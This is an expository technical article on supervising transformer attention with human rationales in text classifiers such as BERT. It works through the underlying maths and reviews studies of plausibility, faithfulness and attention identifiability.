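# Why supervising attention over contextualized tokens may not constrain a model's computation

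## How attention is trained on human rationales

Attention supervision trains a text classifier on texts, their labels and human rationales, which are the words a person marked as the reason for each label. Researchers have applied it to hate speech detection, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The classifiers are transformers, neural networks whose layers repeatedly update each position in a text with a weighted average over all positions. Attention supervision adds a penalty during training when these attention weights differ from the human rationale. Researchers hope that a model whose attention falls on the right words will also base its predictions on them.

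Whether this training constrains the model's computation is disputed. Critics argue that the penalty controls only where some of the attention weights fall, and that the model can keep predicting from the same evidence as before. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, describe such a model as "hacking" the loss. The dispute depends on what an attention weight multiplies, and one short review is enough to illustrate this.

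### One review in a BERT classifier

*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with the review "I hate this movie". Suppose an annotator labels it negative and marks "hate" as the reason. The classifier is BERT, a transformer from Google that is often used in studies of attention supervision. BERT's input starts with a special token, [CLS], and ends with a separator token (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), so the four-word review takes up six positions. In BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, each position starts as a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its place in the sequence and one for the sentence it belongs to. At this stage, the vector for "hate" contains no information from the other words.

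The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. The design of a head comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ and divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$. A softmax then exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum:

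$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

These $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights. They are positive and sum to one for each $i$. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

If position $i$ is [CLS] and we ignore the special tokens, the scaled dot products with the four words might be −0.69, 0.41, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 4, gives weights of 0.125 for "I", 0.375 for "hate" and 0.25 for each of the other two words. The head's output at [CLS] is the average of the four words' value vectors under these weights. A weight determines how much of a value vector enters the average, but doesn't affect what that vector contains.

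All 12 heads work in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a further matrix $W^O$. A residual connection then adds this to the vector that was already at the position, and a normalisation step rescales the sum:

$$x_i' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(x_i + \mathrm{Concat}(o_i^{1}, \dots, o_i^{12})\,W^O\right)$$

Next comes a feed-forward network, two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, which transforms each position separately. It has a residual connection of its own:

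$$x_i'' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(x_i' + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i')\right)$$

Attention is therefore the only step that moves content from one position to another. Each layer adds a vector to the one already at a position, so earlier content remains unless the added vector cancels it. After the twelfth layer, the classifier multiplies the final [CLS] vector by a matrix with one row per label, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. The classifier does not use the final word vectors directly.

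### From marked words to a loss

Training minimises a joint loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{attn}}$$

The first term is the classification loss, usually cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The second measures the distance between the attention weights and the human rationale, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that distance in the total loss. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1.8 and chose 1.0 for BERT. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, used 10. These values are closer than they appear because Stacey and colleagues sum the squared errors over the tokens of a text, while Eilertsen and colleagues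 average them. For a post of 20 tokens, a weight of 10 on the average equals a weight of 0.5 on the sum.

A rationale usually arrives as a list of zeros and ones, here (0, 1, 0, 0). Attention weights sum to one, so a rationale with several marked words needs converting first. Stacey and colleagues divide each entry $e_i$ by the number of marked words:

$$d_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k}$$

With "hate" alone marked, the target stays (0, 1, 0, 0). Had the annotator marked "movie" as well, it would be (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). The mean squared error of the weights computed above, against the one-word target, is

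$$\frac{(0.125-0)^2 + (0.375-1)^2 + (0.25-0)^2 + (0.25-0)^2}{4} = \frac{0.531}{4} \approx 0.133$$

If training moves the weights to (0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02), the error falls to about 0.001.

A softmax spreads the target over all the tokens. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) use one in *HateXplain*, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. They average the zeros and ones from two or three annotators and pass the result through a softmax. For the review, this gives (0.175, 0.475, 0.175, 0.175). The original attention weights have a mean squared error of about 0.006 against this target, compared with 0.133 against the one-word target. In long texts the target becomes nearly flat. If one word among 100 tokens is marked, it gets 0.027 and each of the others gets 0.010. Mathew and colleagues sharpen the target by dividing the entries by a number, called the temperature, before the exponential.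 A temperature of 0.2 would raise the target for "hate" to 0.98. Posts labeled "normal" have no rationale, so their target is the same value at every token.

Eilertsen and colleagues skip the conversion and compare attention with the raw zeros and ones. Attention weights sum to one, so they cannot match a target that contains two or more ones, and the loss cannot reach zero for such targets. The loss is still lowest when the weights are equal across the marked words, as in the normalised target. The researchers apply the penalty only to offensive or hateful posts that have a rationale.

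The distance measure varies too. Ferreira and colleagues use mean absolute error, and Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, use binary cross-entropy, which treats each token as a separate yes-or-no question. An early example, *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the review, the divergence is ln(1/0.375), or 0.98, because the target is zero for every word except "hate", so only the weight on that word counts. Herrewijnen and colleagues review some looser losses. One penalises the total weight on unmarked words but allows any split among marked words. Another requires only that every marked word get more weight than every unmarked one.

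None of these losses includes the value vectors of the supervised head. Each loss compares the attention weights, which depend on queries and keys, with a target. Its gradient reaches the lower layers because the queries and keys are computed from their outputs, but it constrains those layers only as far as they affect the supervised weights.

### Which weights the loss covers

Most studies supervise a small fraction of a model's attention weights. BERT-base has 144 heads, each with 36 weights on a text with six positions, for a total of 5,184. Studies usually supervise the weights from [CLS], because the prediction comes from that position. *Learning to Explain* (2026), which reads the attention patterns of a frozen BERT, describes [CLS] as collecting information from the input through self-attention in all layers. A loss on the last layer's attention supervises only the last stage of this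 process.

Stacey and colleagues supervise the last layer because it gave better results than earlier ones. They tried supervising each head in turn, ranked the heads by how much this helped, and supervised three of them in their main BERT experiments, leaving the others free to keep different roles. For the six-position review, this supervises 18 of the 5,184 attention weights. Ferreira and colleagues supervise the average over all heads of the top layer. When a rationale has two words, the average can match the target even if half the heads attend only to one word and half only to the other.

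Eilertsen and colleagues supervised only head 7 in layer 8. They found similar classification and agreement scores for every head and for layers 6 to 11. If almost any head in the upper half of the network works about as well, it is probably easy to train a head to match a rationale, whatever it did before.

Jayaram and Allaway supervise attention in all heads and layers, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues. One variant in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) averages the weights that a token receives from every position, so it includes attention between words as well as attention from [CLS]. Stacey and colleagues also tested adding a new attention layer on top of BERT and supervising its weights. The classifier then predicts the label from the sum of BERT's final vectors, weighted by the supervised attention.

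### Positions and words

In the first layer, an attention weight on the position of "hate" applies to the vector for that word. In the twelfth, it applies to a contextualized representation, a vector to which eleven layers have added information from other positions. By then the vector at "hate" can carry content from "movie" or from a punctuation mark. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) object to the common practice of drawing attention as lines between words, because the weights connect mixtures of several words.

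BERT's training had to account for the same mixing of information between words. BERT learns language by predicting words from the context on both sides. Devlin and colleagues explain that in a network of several layers, a word could indirectly "see itself" through its neighbours, which would make the task trivial. They therefore hide a share of the words from the model during pre-training.

In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) write that attention weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully. They suggest this mixing is the reason, writing that the problem "likely owes to encoders entangling inputs". An encoder is the stack of layers that turns tokens into contextualized representations. The remark is a conjecture, made in a survey of related work, about interpreting attention in trained models. The argument against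 attention supervision extends it to training. If a weight on a position is not a weight on a word, then training the model to put more weight on the position need not make it use the word. The strength of this argument depends on how much content moves between positions, which has to be measured.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and reliance

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. Studies of rationales usually measure plausibility as agreement with the words that annotators marked. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human explanations to explain a model's decisions. Its explanations may read well,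 but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model decided.

Supervised attention may also be unfaithful to the model's computation. It is trained to match annotators' rationales, so later agreement with annotators shows that the training worked and is not evidence of faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence in a model's output.

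A model's reliance on a token is the degree to which changing the token's content changes the prediction. It is a property of the model, not of any explanation. If replacing "hate" with "love" lowers the probability of a negative label from 0.95 to 0.10, the model relies heavily on that word, whatever its attention weights are. Attention supervision trains attention to be more human-like in order to change the model's reliance.

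DeYoung and colleagues propose two simple tests of faithfulness, both of which delete words and run the model again. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $j$ on text $x$, and $r$ for the words in the rationale under test. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when the rationale is taken out:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

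If the model gives "negative" 0.95 on the full review and 0.55 on "I this movie", the score is 0.40. A high score means that the words mattered. Sufficiency compares the full text with the rationale alone:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Kamp and colleagues give an example from a film review. Their model's confidence in the correct positive label is 0.6 on the full sentence and 0.8 on the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" alone, so sufficiency is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A value of zero means the rationale is enough by itself, and a high value means the remaining words contributed a good deal. Here the score is negative because the rest of the sentence lowered the model's confidence.

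These scores measure different things depending on where $r$ comes from. DeYoung and colleagues use the tokens that an explanation method ranks highest, so their scores test the method. On film reviews, they compared unsupervised attention with LIME, which explains a prediction by running the model on many altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with annotators (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Kamp and colleagues use the human rationale as $r$, which comes closer to measuring the model's reliance on the marked words. In both uses, deletion leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, and a model may react to the breakage, as Kamp and colleagues acknowledge.

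In Eilertsen and colleagues' results, supervising attention raised plausibility fourfold but hardly changed the faithfulness scores. Plausibility, measured as overlap with human rationales, rose from 0.130 for plain BERT's attention to 0.539 for the supervised model's. Comprehensiveness fell slightly, from 0.447 to 0.417, while sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013. The scores don't establish whether supervision changed which words the model relied on, because the test deleted the words that each model's own attention weighted most, and these differed between the two models.

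### Three claims of different strength

The objection to attention supervision has several versions, which need different evidence. A planted cue illustrates the differences. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered the punctuation in a set of film reviews so that negative reviews contained question marks and positive ones contained exclamation marks. These marks are spurious cues, meaning that they predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a classifier has learned to use them.

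The possibility claim is that a model can satisfy the attention loss without changing what it relies on. In the example, the first eleven layers could carry the content of the question mark to the position of "hate", and the supervised head in the last layer could then give that position nearly all its weight. The attention loss would be close to zero, but the prediction would still depend on the question mark. Either a derivation from the architecture or one trained model that behaves this way would prove the claim, and examples of models whose reliance did change don't refute it.

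The tendency claim is that ordinary training usually ends in such a model. Constructing one by hand can't establish this, because training may rarely find that solution. Testing the claim requires comparing models trained with and without the attention loss, at the settings people actually use, over several random starts and preferably several tasks. It also requires a measure of reliance other than the supervised weights. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a change in the supervised attention is necessary but not sufficient to show greater reliance on the marked words. They therefore check with attribution methods, which score each input token by its influence on the prediction and were not used in training. They average over 15 random starts, but use only one pretrained model and train on one sentiment dataset. Attribution methods can also be wrong, so agreement among several is stronger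 evidence than the result of one.

Two studies suggest that attention supervision may sometimes change what a model relies on. One sound counterexample would be enough to refute the stronger claim that it never does. When Ferreira and colleagues supervised a score that combines attention across all layers and pushed the loss close to its minimum, the other attribution methods also shifted towards the human rationales, though classification performance fell somewhat. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that training on human rationales made their models less sensitive to strong spurious cues.

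## The case that supervised attention guides the model

A label gives a classifier the right answer but doesn't show which words justify it, so a model can lower its classification loss by relying on a spurious cue. Human rationales mark those words. Researchers who supervise attention reason that a head with more weight on the marked words passes on more of their content, and that later layers learn to predict from it. Stacey and colleagues describe this as teaching a model how a person would approach the task, so that it learns features that also work on other datasets.

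Proponents also expect the model's attention weights to explain its predictions. Eilertsen and colleagues point out that the model produces these weights along with each prediction, whereas methods such as LIME need extra computation and may not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

### Early evidence

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko introduced human rationales in 2007 and found that they improved sentiment classification, as Mathew and colleagues recount. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) tested whether rationales could make up for scarce data. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, on 200 labelled reviews for each of six tasks, such as judging whether a guest liked a hotel's location. Supervising attention directly with the rationales raised accuracy on four tasks and lowered it on two. On the three hotel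 tasks, average accuracy was 85.2% with rationales and 84.9% without.

Attention targets from a model with far more labelled data worked much better, at 90.0%. Bao and colleagues conclude that human rationales are not an adequate substitute for machine attention, because they are all-or-nothing, vary between annotators and are not tailored to the model's architecture. They therefore trained another network to convert rationales into targets that resemble a well-trained model's attention, which raised the hotel average to 88.4%. A classifier without rationales needed between 800 and 3,100 labelled reviews to do as well as this method did with 200. Attention targets clearly affected what the network learned, but unconverted human rationales were not the most useful targets.

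In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) compared two versions of a network that classified film reviews from a weighted sum of sentence vectors. One version learned the weights from human rationales. For 166 reviews that both versions classified correctly, crowd workers judged which version's three highest-weighted sentences better explained the classification. They preferred the supervised version's sentences for 43% of reviews and the unsupervised version's for 20%, and judged the rest equal. The supervised version's accuracy was 90.0% and the unsupervised version's was 88.5%, a difference of three reviews in a test set of 200.

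The workers judged whether the sentences supported the label, which tests plausibility. When both networks got a review wrong, Strout and colleagues noticed that the supervised one tended to select sentences that supported its mistake, as a faithful explanation should, but they had too few cases to be sure. The networks also encoded each sentence separately, so a low weight on a sentence reduced its influence. BERT's representations are contextualized, so a low weight on a token does not guarantee that the token has less influence.

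### Hate speech and natural language inference

Mathew and colleagues built HateXplain, the first hate speech dataset with word-level rationales. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and recorded the community it targeted (*Bi-Attention HateXplain*, 2026). The researchers trained BERT and a recurrent network with and without attention supervision. They report that the models trained on rationales showed less unintended bias towards the targeted communities. One measure of bias is the probability that a model scores a random toxic post above a random normal one when both mention an identity group (AUC). For BERT, this rose from 0.762 to 0.807. Macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally, rose from 0.674 to 0.687.

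Despite these gains, in the results that Eilertsen and colleagues reproduce, the supervised BERT's attention agreed less with the human rationales on test posts than plain BERT's did. The word-level score fell from 0.497 to 0.411, and sufficiency worsened from 0.057 to 0.160. In the recurrent network, however, agreement rose from 0.369 to 0.506. So at least for BERT, better classification and lower bias are not evidence that the model learned to attend to the marked words.

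Stacey and colleagues provide stronger evidence on generalisation. Models for natural language inference receive two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, but often learn to guess the answer from the hypothesis alone. The researchers trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, with rationales from crowd workers, and averaged the results over 25 random starts.

| Test set | BERT (%) | Supervised BERT (%) |
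|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard, pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MultiNLI, a different dataset | 72.40 | 73.28 |
| HANS, pairs on which common grammatical shortcuts fail | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI, pairs that people wrote to mislead models | 31.81 | 31.41 |

Supervision helped on every set except ANLI, although the gain on HANS was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Shuffling the targets lowered accuracy below the unsupervised model's, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gains. Supervision removed about 4% of the errors on both SNLI-hard and the full test set, which doesn't show that it weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut in particular. Stacey and colleagues emphasise that the improvement in points was twice as large on SNLI-hard, but the unsupervised model also made errors twice as often there.

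Their analysis of attention also shows that the penalty changed more than the weights it supervised. In the final layer, the premise and the separator after it received 23% of the attention from [CLS] in plain BERT and 51% with all 12 heads supervised. In the layer below, which had no supervision, the premise's share rose from 31% to 54%, and it rose just as much when the researchers supervised only three heads. However, attention to the premise does not measure how much the model relies on it.

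### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen and colleagues published their method, Supervised Rational Attention, in November 2025. They trained BERT-base on HateXplain for five epochs and supervised a single attention head, head 7 in layer 8. They counted a word as part of the rationale if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale had marked it. *Disagreeing Rationales* argues that majority votes like this discard information in a task where annotators may reasonably disagree about both the label and the words that support it.

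The main score for agreement with annotators is IoU F1. It compares the words that the attention head selects, $M_i$, with the words that people marked, $H_i$, and counts a post as a match when the two sets overlap by more than half:

$$\text{IoU F1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|M_i \cap H_i|}{|M_i \cup H_i|} > 0.5\right]$$

If annotators marked four words and the head selects three of them and no other words, the overlap is 3/4 and the post counts. The researchers varied the weight of the attention loss, $\alpha$, from 0 to 100. They repeated the experiment on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments, using a Portuguese BERT, BERTimbau.

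| $\alpha$ | IoU F1, English | Macro F1, English | IoU F1, Portuguese | Macro F1, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.671 | 0.000 | 0.903 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.670 | 0.387 | 0.916 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.685 | 0.611 | 0.916 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.906 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.694 | 0.751 | 0.905 |

Agreement between attention and human rationales rose steadily with $\alpha$, while classification performance hardly changed. In English, the correlation went from −0.08 to 0.65. At $\alpha = 10$, the setting Eilertsen and colleagues chose, 94% of the words the head selected were in the human rationale, and it selected 58% of the words in the rationale. They conclude that the model learns to focus on the same evidence as the annotators, with little loss in performance.

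One of their examples fits this conclusion. A post compares refugees to rabid foxes, and its correct label is hate speech. The model trained without attention supervision gave that label a probability of 7%, and the model trained with it gave 39%. But both predicted "offensive", and two separately trained models can differ this much on a single post for other reasons.

### Agreement, accuracy and sufficiency

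The rise in IoU F1 shows that the head learned to match the annotators, but not that the prediction depends on the marked words. The head also learned this easily. With a penalty 200 times weaker than the chosen one ($\alpha = 0.05$), IoU F1 already reached about 70% of its highest value in English.

The scores near zero at $\alpha = 0$ also describe only one head, not the whole model. In one Portuguese example, an unsupervised model placed 63% of its attention on [CLS], which can't be part of a rationale. With SHAP, an attribution method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of words, unsupervised BERTimbau reached an IoU F1 of 0.660. This comparison used another trained copy of the model and a sample of the offensive comments, but it suggests that BERTimbau already relied on many of the marked words when head 7 placed little attention on them.

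Stable accuracy could mean that supervision moved the model to better evidence that happened to predict the labels equally well, or that it left the decision almost unchanged. The test posts come from the same dataset as the training posts, so a spurious cue would work on both. Comparing the supervised and unsupervised models' predictions post by post could help if we also knew how often two unsupervised models disagree, but Eilertsen and colleagues report only overall scores.

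Eilertsen and colleagues' fairness results fit the second explanation better. On a measure of how well a model catches toxic posts about identity groups, their model scored 0.835, against 0.757 for Mathew and colleagues' plain BERT. But their model also scored 0.817 at $\alpha = 0$ and 0.820 at $\alpha = 100$, so most of the improvement must come from other differences in training. The slight fall in comprehensiveness is also measured against Mathew and colleagues' BERT. Eilertsen and colleagues don't report comprehensiveness for their own unsupervised model, and a gap of 0.030 could easily come from a different training setup.

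The change in sufficiency, from 0.057 to −0.013, is the best evidence for their conclusion. Unlike IoU F1, sufficiency requires running the model on altered text, and the training loss doesn't target it directly. The words selected by the supervised head are enough, on their own, to keep the model as confident as it was on the full post. The supervised model is therefore better at providing a short passage that supports the prediction.

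It's less clear that the model itself changed, because supervision also changed the words being tested. Mathew and colleagues' plain BERT improved from 0.057 to 0.008 when LIME, rather than the model's own attention, chose the words. Choosing better words thus gives most of the improvement seen with supervision, without changing the model. The missing control is to run the unsupervised model on the words the supervised head selects. If it were as confident as the supervised model, supervision would have improved the selection without changing how the model decides.

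A model can also use other evidence when its sufficiency score is near or below zero. Eilertsen and colleagues interpret their comprehensiveness score as a sign that the model uses the wider context along with the highlighted words. In another of their examples, a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, the supervised head gave 99% of its attention to the slur, but the model still correctly classified the post as normal. The slur alone would hardly justify that label, so information about its context probably reached the prediction too. That information could have come through the contextualized representation at the slur's position or by a route around the head.

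In Portuguese, the supervised model's sufficiency was similar, at −0.036, but its comprehensiveness was 0.454. LIME's comprehensiveness on unsupervised BERTimbau was 0.909, so deleting the words LIME selected lowered that model's confidence about twice as much. The models and samples differ here as well, but the comparison is no evidence that supervised attention finds the words that matter most.

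### Newer tests in retrieval and vision

A study of document search offers better evidence that the model changed. In *Beyond Topical Similarity*, Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the passage in a clinical trial report that answers a query. The model compares the query's [CLS] vector with each passage's [CLS] vector. An extra loss pulled the last layer's attention, averaged over heads, towards evidence that experts had marked, with more weight on nouns and verbs than on function words.

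| Strength of attention loss | IoU F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.106 | 0.202 |
| 0.01 | 0.157 | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.190 |
| 0.05 | 0.170 | 0.094 | 0.111 | 0.175 |

Sufficiency improved by more than half, while agreement with the experts barely changed, so a better choice of words explains the improvement less convincingly than it did for hate speech. The model also had not simply become less sensitive to its input, because comprehensiveness would then have fallen too. The attention loss probably changed how the model scored passages, but the change made retrieval worse. Recall@1, the share of relevant passages that the model ranked first, fell from 20% to 17%. The researchers used a single random seed, and they acknowledge that attention may not always reflect the model's reasoning.

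Their loss may also have been too weak to move attention far. According to the paper's formulas, the loss applies a second softmax to the attention weights before comparing them with the target. In a passage of 128 tokens, this turns even a weight of 1 into about 0.02, so the loss compares the target with a nearly flat distribution.

In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to images. They trained six vision models on three datasets, with a penalty for attention outside the object in the picture. By "attention" they mean a heat map from Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal features by their effect on the score for the correct class. Because it includes this effect, the map is closer than an attention weight to showing what the model relies on. To test the maps, they measured the model's confidence as they removed pixels in order of importance, then as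 they added pixels to a black image in the same order. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second.

The supervised models did better on both tests. The area under the confidence curve was 13.6% lower for removal and 6.4% higher for insertion than in models without supervision. The paper's headline improvements of 39% and 35% are relative to models supervised with rougher, automatically generated regions. As with sufficiency, each model's own map determined which pixels were removed or inserted, so a better map could account for some of the difference even if supervision didn't change the evidence the model used.

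Accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, so the training did change some decisions. On breast ultrasound images, one model improved from 71.9% to 83.8%. But the models trained on rough regions were about as accurate overall as those trained on exact outlines, even though their heat maps overlapped with the objects by at most 12.5%, compared with 34% to 81%. Focusing heat maps on the right region therefore can't be the main reason for the gains.

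### Plausibility as the standard

Supporters of attention-based explanations can also reject the faithfulness tests. *Learning to Explain* (January 2026) gives three objections. First, deleting words leaves broken text. Second, a network may have several routes to the same answer, so its prediction can stay the same after a word it normally uses is deleted. Third, no one has an independent record of the model's reasoning to check the tests against. The paper concludes that agreement with human rationales is a more principled standard where people need to understand a model's output.

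The first two objections are good reasons to interpret deletion scores with caution, but they don't make agreement with people a measure of the model's reasoning. The paper's own method, ExpNet, illustrates the difference between the two. ExpNet is a small network that takes 24 attention weights for each word, from the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, and predicts whether a person would mark the word. After training on two other tasks, it scored 0.473 on HateXplain for word-level agreement with annotators, compared with 0.362 for BERT's averaged attention.

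BERT's weights stayed frozen throughout, so its predictions and what it relied on didn't change, yet plausibility improved by almost a third. Attention supervision does update the model's weights, so it may also change what the model relies on, but greater agreement with annotators isn't enough to show that it has.

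## Why different attention weights can produce the same output

A head's output is a weighted average, so different attention weights can produce the same output. If they do, a model could match the human rationales without changing its predictions. Brunner and colleagues proved that, apart from some extreme cases, such alternative weights always exist in a transformer once the text is long enough.

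### The theorem

Brunner and colleagues write a head's output as the product $AT$, where $A$ holds the attention weights, with one row for each position the head updates. Row $j$ of $T$ is the value vector at position $j$, multiplied by the head's share of the output matrix $W^O$. Attention weights are identifiable if, for a given $T$, the head's output determines them uniquely.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the rows of $T$ have two dimensions:

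$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) then give the same output:

$$0.4\,(1,0) + 0.4\,(0,1) + 0.1\,(1,1) + 0.1\,(0,0) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

$$0.1\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + 0.4\,(1,1) + 0.4\,(0,0) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The share of attention on tokens 3 and 4 rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but the output stays the same, and so does everything the network computes from it.

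The two sets of weights differ by (−0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3). Multiplying this difference by $T$ gives zero, because the third row of $T$ is the sum of the first two and the fourth row is zero. The vectors that give zero when multiplied by $T$ form its left null space. Adding one of them to the weights never changes the output, so the size of this space determines how many alternative weights produce the same output.

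For a text of $n$ tokens, $T$ is the product of three matrices: the $n$ contextualized representations, the matrix that turns them into value vectors, and the head's share of $W^O$. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, and a product cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. Since value vectors have only $d_v$ dimensions,

$$\text{rank}(T) \le \min(n, d_v)$$

The null space has $n - \text{rank}(T)$ dimensions, which is at least $n - d_v$ when the text has more tokens than the head has dimensions.

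The new weights must also form a probability distribution, so they must sum to one, which means the added vector must sum to zero. Brunner and colleagues include this linear condition by appending a column of ones to $T$. The extra column raises the rank by at most one, so at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions remain.

Finally, no weight may be negative. A softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them all positive. The step can grow until one of the weights reaches zero. In the example, adding (−1, −1, 1, 1) times any number between −0.1 and 0.4 keeps every weight positive, and the total weight on tokens 3 and 4 can range from almost 0 to almost 1.

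When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, there is less room to change the weights without changing the output. The other weights are close to zero and can barely fall, so any large shift must move weight from that token to the others. The output then stays the same only if that token's value vector is a weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors.

### How much freedom this gives a supervised model

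BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so the theorem guarantees that different attention weights can produce the same output for texts of 66 tokens or more. For a text of 100 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 100 − 64 − 1 = 35 dimensions without changing the output. The theorem does not guarantee any alternative weights for a text of 40 tokens.

Many texts in datasets with human rationales are short. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) report average lengths of 19 tokens for SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and 14 for SNLI, where their model attends only to the premise. Full IMDB film reviews average 179. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so its token counts are somewhat higher, but most SST and SNLI examples still fall below the threshold. On these texts, changing the weights changes the head's output unless the value vectors happen to be linearly dependent.

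Exact dependence seems to be rare. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) measured the rank of $T$ in a one-layer transformer trained on IMDB. The rank equalled the number of tokens in texts of up to 64 tokens and stayed at 64 for longer texts. But near-dependence may be common. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) found that, for most heads in the final layer of a pretrained language model, fewer than half of the dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance in the value vectors. If BERT's heads are similar, some large shifts in attention would change the output only slightly, even on short texts.

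Free dimensions help a supervised model only if changing the weights along them brings the weights closer to the human rationale. Suppose an annotator marks tokens 3 and 4 in the example, so that the target is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Moving from the first set of weights to the second reduces the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.01 without changing the output. If the annotator marks only token 3, the target is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the error can fall from 0.285 to only 0.125 while the output stays at (0.5, 0.5). Matching this target exactly would require putting all the weight on token 3, which would change the output to (1, 1).

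In a text of 100 tokens, the attention weights can vary in 99 independent directions, since they must sum to one, and at least 35 of these leave the output unchanged. If the difference between the attention and the rationale pointed in a random direction, roughly 35% of the squared error could be removed without changing the output. For a text of 179 tokens, the figure would be 64%. Both figures are lower when we account for the fact that weights cannot be negative. The theorem therefore allows a supervised head to move its attention closer to the rationale without changing its output, but usually not to match the rationale completely.

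In real training, the model has more freedom than this because it needs to preserve only its prediction, not the head's whole output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, point out that a classifier with two labels reduces all 179 weights on an average IMDB review to a single number. Suppose the score in the example is the sum of the two output dimensions. Putting all the weight on token 2 changes the output from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), but the score is still 1. If the score is a linear function of the head's output, the weights only have to sum to one and keep the score the same, so even for a 40-token text they can vary in 38 dimensions.

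Second, the theorem assumes that the value vectors are fixed, but training can change them. For example, training can lead the model to carry the content of a question mark to the position of "hate".

### The 2019 dispute over alternative weights

Jain and Wallace showed experimentally that predictions often stay about the same after large changes in attention. They used a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, followed by one attention layer. For each test text, they kept the network fixed and replaced only the attention weights.

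One experiment shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For a negative film review in which "waste" had received much of the attention, the median change was 0.006. Another experiment searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by at most 0.01. For the same review, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. Records of patients with a diabetes diagnosis were an exception, probably because a few words in them determine the label.

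Jain and Wallace concluded that one can't say a model made a prediction because it attended to particular words. They still listed training attention on human rationales as a promising way to make attention more informative. Their experiments give a reason to doubt this, since a network whose predictions barely depend on its attention weights could learn new ones without changing its predictions much.

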